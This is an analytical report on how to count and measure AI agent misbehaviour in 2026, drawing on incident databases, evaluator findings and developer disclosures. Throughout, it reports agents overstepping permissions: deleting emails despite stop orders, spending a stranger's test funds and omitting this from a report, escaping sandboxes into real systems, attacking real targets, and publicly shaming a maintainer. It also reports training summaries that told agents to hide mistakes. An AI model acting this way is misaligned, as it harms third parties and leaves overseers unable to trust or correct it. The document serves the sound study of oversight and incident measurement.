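Developers want more from their models than plain obedience. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), faithfulness is the foundation, but it does not mean following instructions to the letter. A model should work out what OpenAI, the developer and the user want, and use judgement where its understanding is incomplete. For example, a model helping someone compare job offers may take into account that the person once mentioned wanting predictable hours, as long as it states this assumption and lets them correct it.

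The Spec also limits that judgement. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi quotes a passage from the October version that rejects both following instructions only literally, which fails in cases nobody anticipated, and privately deciding what people really want, which substitutes the model's judgement for theirs. So a model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. Under the new text, models should also support correction and shutdown, and should not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step.

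This makes incidents harder to count, because a refusal can be correct and literal compliance can be a fault. The Spec is also only an aim, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits current models do not yet fully reflect it.

### 698 incidents on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a research organisation in London, has made the largest count of agents misbehaving in real use. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. To get evidence of what a system had done, they collected only posts with an image or a link to a shared conversation. The posts also had to mention AI and contain either a word suggesting misbehaviour or a reaction such as shock.

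A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, read the rest, including the screenshots, and scored them out of 9. To be kept, a post needed a score of at least 5, which means that there is clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert and that innocent explanations are less plausible. Finally, the researchers merged posts about the same event and removed laboratory experiments.

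| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

In one incident, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored repeated orders to stop. In another, a system blocked from deleting files deleted them another way. The highest score, 8, went to an agent that had offered code to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When the volunteer who maintains the library rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him. Its owner later released the agent's standing instructions, which contained no direction to do anything like this.

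Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they count "scheming-related" incidents, which include openly breaking a rule. About three quarters of the 698 incidents scored 5, the lowest score for inclusion. They found no catastrophic incidents, and most of the harm was minor or easy to undo. Bordoloi, a columnist who accuses the study of alarmism, argues that its language claims more than its data can support. That is a fair criticism of the word "scheming", but not a reason to dismiss the deleted emails.

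The scoring seems reasonable. On 52 test posts, two human experts agreed with each other at 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and Claude agreed with the experts' consensus at 0.77. But the experts and Claude judged only what people had chosen to post, and screenshots can be faked. Some of the evidence about motives consists of a system's confession after an angry user confronted it. One agent said it had invented results "so you'd stop being angry", but a model inclined to agree with users might also agree with an accusation.

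CLTR has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with UK government backing. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year so far. Software developers using AI at work posted most of them.

### Why the counts give no rate

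Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives about 0.4%, but this is not the share of AI use that goes wrong. The 183,420 posts are what remained after the researchers had searched for signs of trouble and thrown away everything that clearly lacked them. People who had an uneventful afternoon with a coding agent do not appear in the total at all. The number of incidents in the count depends on several quantities:

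incidents counted = tasks × incidents per task × share that someone notices and posts × share that the search finds

Only the number of counted incidents is known, and it was 319 in the final month of the study. Suppose people gave agents 100 million tasks that month. If one incident in ten was counted, there were 3,190 incidents, or about 3 in every 100,000 tasks. If only one in a thousand was counted, there were 319,000, or about 3 in every 1,000 tasks. A count of 319 is consistent with both rates, although the second is a hundred times the first.

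The growth is hard to interpret for the same reason. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about misbehaving AI does not by itself explain the increase. But a threefold rise in the use of agents could account for most of the difference without any change in how the agents behaved. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that heavier use of agents or better reporting may have contributed.

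The Observatory thinks its figures are too low, since somebody has to notice an incident, realise that it matters and post about it on X for it to be counted. The figures probably do understate the number of incidents, but this doesn't show that the rate is high, because the number of tasks is also missing.

Other databases have the same gap and count different things. Entry numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,697 by September 2026, close to the Observatory's total, but entry 1,697 concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate system to track a woman he was seeing, which is human misuse of a system that did as it was told. The OECD's incident monitor groups news stories with the help of AI, so adding up its entries gives a count of news events. Its entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* covers more than a dozen articles about CLTR's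 study, so the study's 698 incidents appear there as one. The monitor automatically labels nearly all of these articles as reports of an incident, but labels one as reporting only a hazard, meaning that no harm had happened yet. The July figures became a separate entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*.

### Incidents found by evaluators

Organisations that test AI can read full transcripts, so they do not depend on users to notice problems. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected the cases for the Frontier Risk Report of February to March 2026 and has since extended the list. It found 18 of them in its own tests of what models can do. Another 24 came from public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its models, and METR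 believes most of those happened in real use. Companies supplied the last two anonymously.

METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. It found both in 25 cases, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs, so routine checks could have caught every case. This is reassuring, although the list could not include cases that nobody caught. METR also chose its own 18 cases because they were interesting, from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. The list therefore shows what kinds of things agents do, but was not meant to show how often they do them.

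The UK AI Security Institute did publish the number of attempts. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in July 2026 in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused it. AISI found no resulting harm. Its figures imply the following rates:

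| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These rates cannot be applied to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Errors in some prompts led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

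It is debatable whether the agents disobeyed. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. But if an employee who was asked to solve a security exercise started deceiving strangers, the lack of an explicit rule against it would be a poor excuse. Misconfiguration does not fully explain the agents' behavior, since it also occurred in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

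In the same month, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this to cheating that training had reinforced, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents taking over one another's goals.

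### Spending from a stranger's account

Many incidents are hard to classify, because an agent can go wrong by ignoring an order, by following one too literally or by being mistaken about its situation. On 26 June 2026 a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family, still in internal training, was working on a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else's crypto wallet to deploy contracts* reports that the task allowed the model to put new contracts, which are small programs, on a test network if it found no existing ones to use. This required a fee in test currency, which has no monetary value, but OpenAI had not given the model any. When the usual free sources failed, the model checked 362 accounts whose access details were publicly known, found one with enough test currency and spent some of it. The contracts worked, but the model's final report left out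 where the funds had come from.

The task did not explicitly ban using other people's accounts, and the model did obey a restriction on what a button in the trading app could do. But no reading of the task, however literal, gave it permission to spend the account holder's funds, so over-literal obedience describes its behavior poorly.

A mistaken belief does not explain much either. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes the model's reasoning, which considered whether using the funds was ethical and concluded that they were effectively abandoned and worthless. The funds were worthless, but the claim that their owner had abandoned them was a guess, and even a good guess would not have given the model permission to use them. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the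 model had relied on its own estimate of the harm when it needed the owner's consent. That counts as disobedience under the definition used here, which covers permissions as well as instructions.

The case is also awkward for a policy of using judgement where instructions run out, because the model did exactly that. The Spec's guidance, published four months later, is that a model should seek clarification when needed and tell people about side effects. Here the model could have reported that it had no funds and stopped. Since its reasoning relied on the currency being worthless, the case is only weak evidence that it would have taken real money. The omission from the report may matter more than the fee, because a supervisor who read only that report would have approved the work, and OpenAI did not discover what happened until 25 September.

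### An exercise that was real

The second case comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. People had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

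Samaa TV's *Anthropic reveals three AI security incidents during internal evaluations* describes how three of the models reacted. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real production systems but continued with its task. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. It then published a malicious software package, which ran on someone's computer before it was removed. An unreleased research model worked out that its targets were real and stopped.

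None of the three models set out to defy its instructions, which were to attack the targets. Mythos 5 is the clearest candidate for a mistaken belief, which its evaluators had given it. Opus 4.7 looks more like it obeyed too literally. It had permission to attack because the targets were supposed to be simulated, and when it saw that they were real, the reason for the permission no longer held, though the wording of the task still applied. According to Anthropic, the models took the real systems to be part of the authorised exercise, and Opus 4.7 may have thought that they were both real and authorised. The research model stopped, which shows that a model could draw the right conclusion, but three cases are too few to tell whether the difference was due to the models or their situations.

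Later work on Mythos 5 seems to weaken the excuse that the model acted on a mistaken belief. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AISI's hacking test as a simulation to find out why the model had targeted real people. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the test. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so the mistaken belief does not explain the attacks very well. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

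OpenAI's new Spec requires the company's models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in a task that someone describes as a simulation, unless they are explicitly instructed not to. So an evaluator's remark that there is no internet would not be enough to justify an attack on a real company. But an evaluator who wrongly believes there is no internet connection could also explicitly tell the model not to treat side effects as real.

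Some of the lesser cases are easier to classify. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a web form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page, which was an ordinary mistake. The same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but not from submitting forms, and Anthropic thinks it was making up sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police department's filters had marked the tip as spam, but the department still objected that Anthropic had taken two months to notice.

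### Evidence that most use goes well

Both worked cases happened in training or testing, and so did the most serious incidents of 2026. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, and even under its permissive conditions, 112 of the 122 runs involved no unsanctioned action. To look for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of evaluations, training and other internal work for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

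Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of less than one in 100 million, but in most of those transcripts Claude had no chance to reach an outside system. Among the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, the rate is about one in 2.3 million. This is a much better basis for optimism than the absence of news reports. However, the rate covers only one severe kind of incident, in mostly internal work, and it depends on how well the scan detected such incidents. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked the set that contained the fourth incident. A search that also counted less serious incidents, such as the unwanted form submissions that Anthropic disclosed in October, would have given a higher rate.

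Rates also differ greatly between models. During training, some of the summaries that OpenAI's agents wrote to continue long tasks contained instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour. OpenAI has published how often it detected this, and Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives the rates as 2.15% of monitored summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra.

Astra's rate is about an eighth of Sol's. The models may differ in more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training. But it does count against the idea that learned systems disobey at a rate developers can't change. Training can also raise the rate, as the cheating before the Hugging Face incident did.

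A long task can need several summaries, so the share of tasks affected may be higher. If a task needed ten summaries, each with the same independent risk as in training, the chance of at least one of these instructions appearing would be about 2.7% with GPT-6 Astra and about 20% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models often suspect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in real use could be better or worse than this.

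### Incidents per task

Only the companies that run the agents have enough records to measure how often the agents misbehave in real use, and these companies choose what to disclose. Fortune (2026) reports that no US law requires OpenAI to make such incidents public. In September OpenAI introduced a voluntary reporting scheme, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports with it. It warned that these were individual cases and did not measure how often its models misbehave. More reports of this kind would add to the list of known failures but would not help anyone estimate how often failures happen.

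A company could estimate how often its agents act outside their instructions and permissions by checking a random sample of customers' tasks, with private details removed. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000. A sample of a million tasks would contain about 100 incidents, enough to put the rate between roughly 80 and 120 in a million with 95% confidence. People cannot read a million transcripts, so a model would have to check them first. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the tasks without an incident, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms along with the 100 real incidents, and people could check all 1,100. The company could estimate how many incidents the model missed by planting known ones in the sample.

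Such a search finds only what somebody has told the model to look for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a way to widen it, in which a reasoning model studies how users respond and works back to what the system did wrong. This would help with failures that annoy the user, but it would not have helped with the test currency, since the final report gave a reader no reason to complain. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues more generally that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. OpenAI took three months to find the payment, which supports her argument.

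The rate should also be calculated for only the tasks in which the agent met an obstacle, such as a missing password or a locked file. Most tasks give an agent no reason to exceed its permissions, so a low overall rate may only mean that most tasks are easy. AISI's and OpenAI's investigations both found that agents went furthest beyond their permissions when a task was very hard or seemed impossible. If customers give agents harder work every year, the overall rate could rise even while the rate for tasks with obstacles falls.

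Developers could then safely rerun the incidents they find in isolation, changing only one thing at a time: adding an explicit ban on the action in one set of reruns, and correcting any mistaken belief the agent had about its situation in the other. An agent that stops after the correction was probably mistaken, and one that stops only when the action is banned was reading its instructions too narrowly. Evaluators can partly fix both faults by writing better instructions. If agents often continued in both sets, better instructions would not be enough, and developers would have to change the training or restrict what the agents can access.
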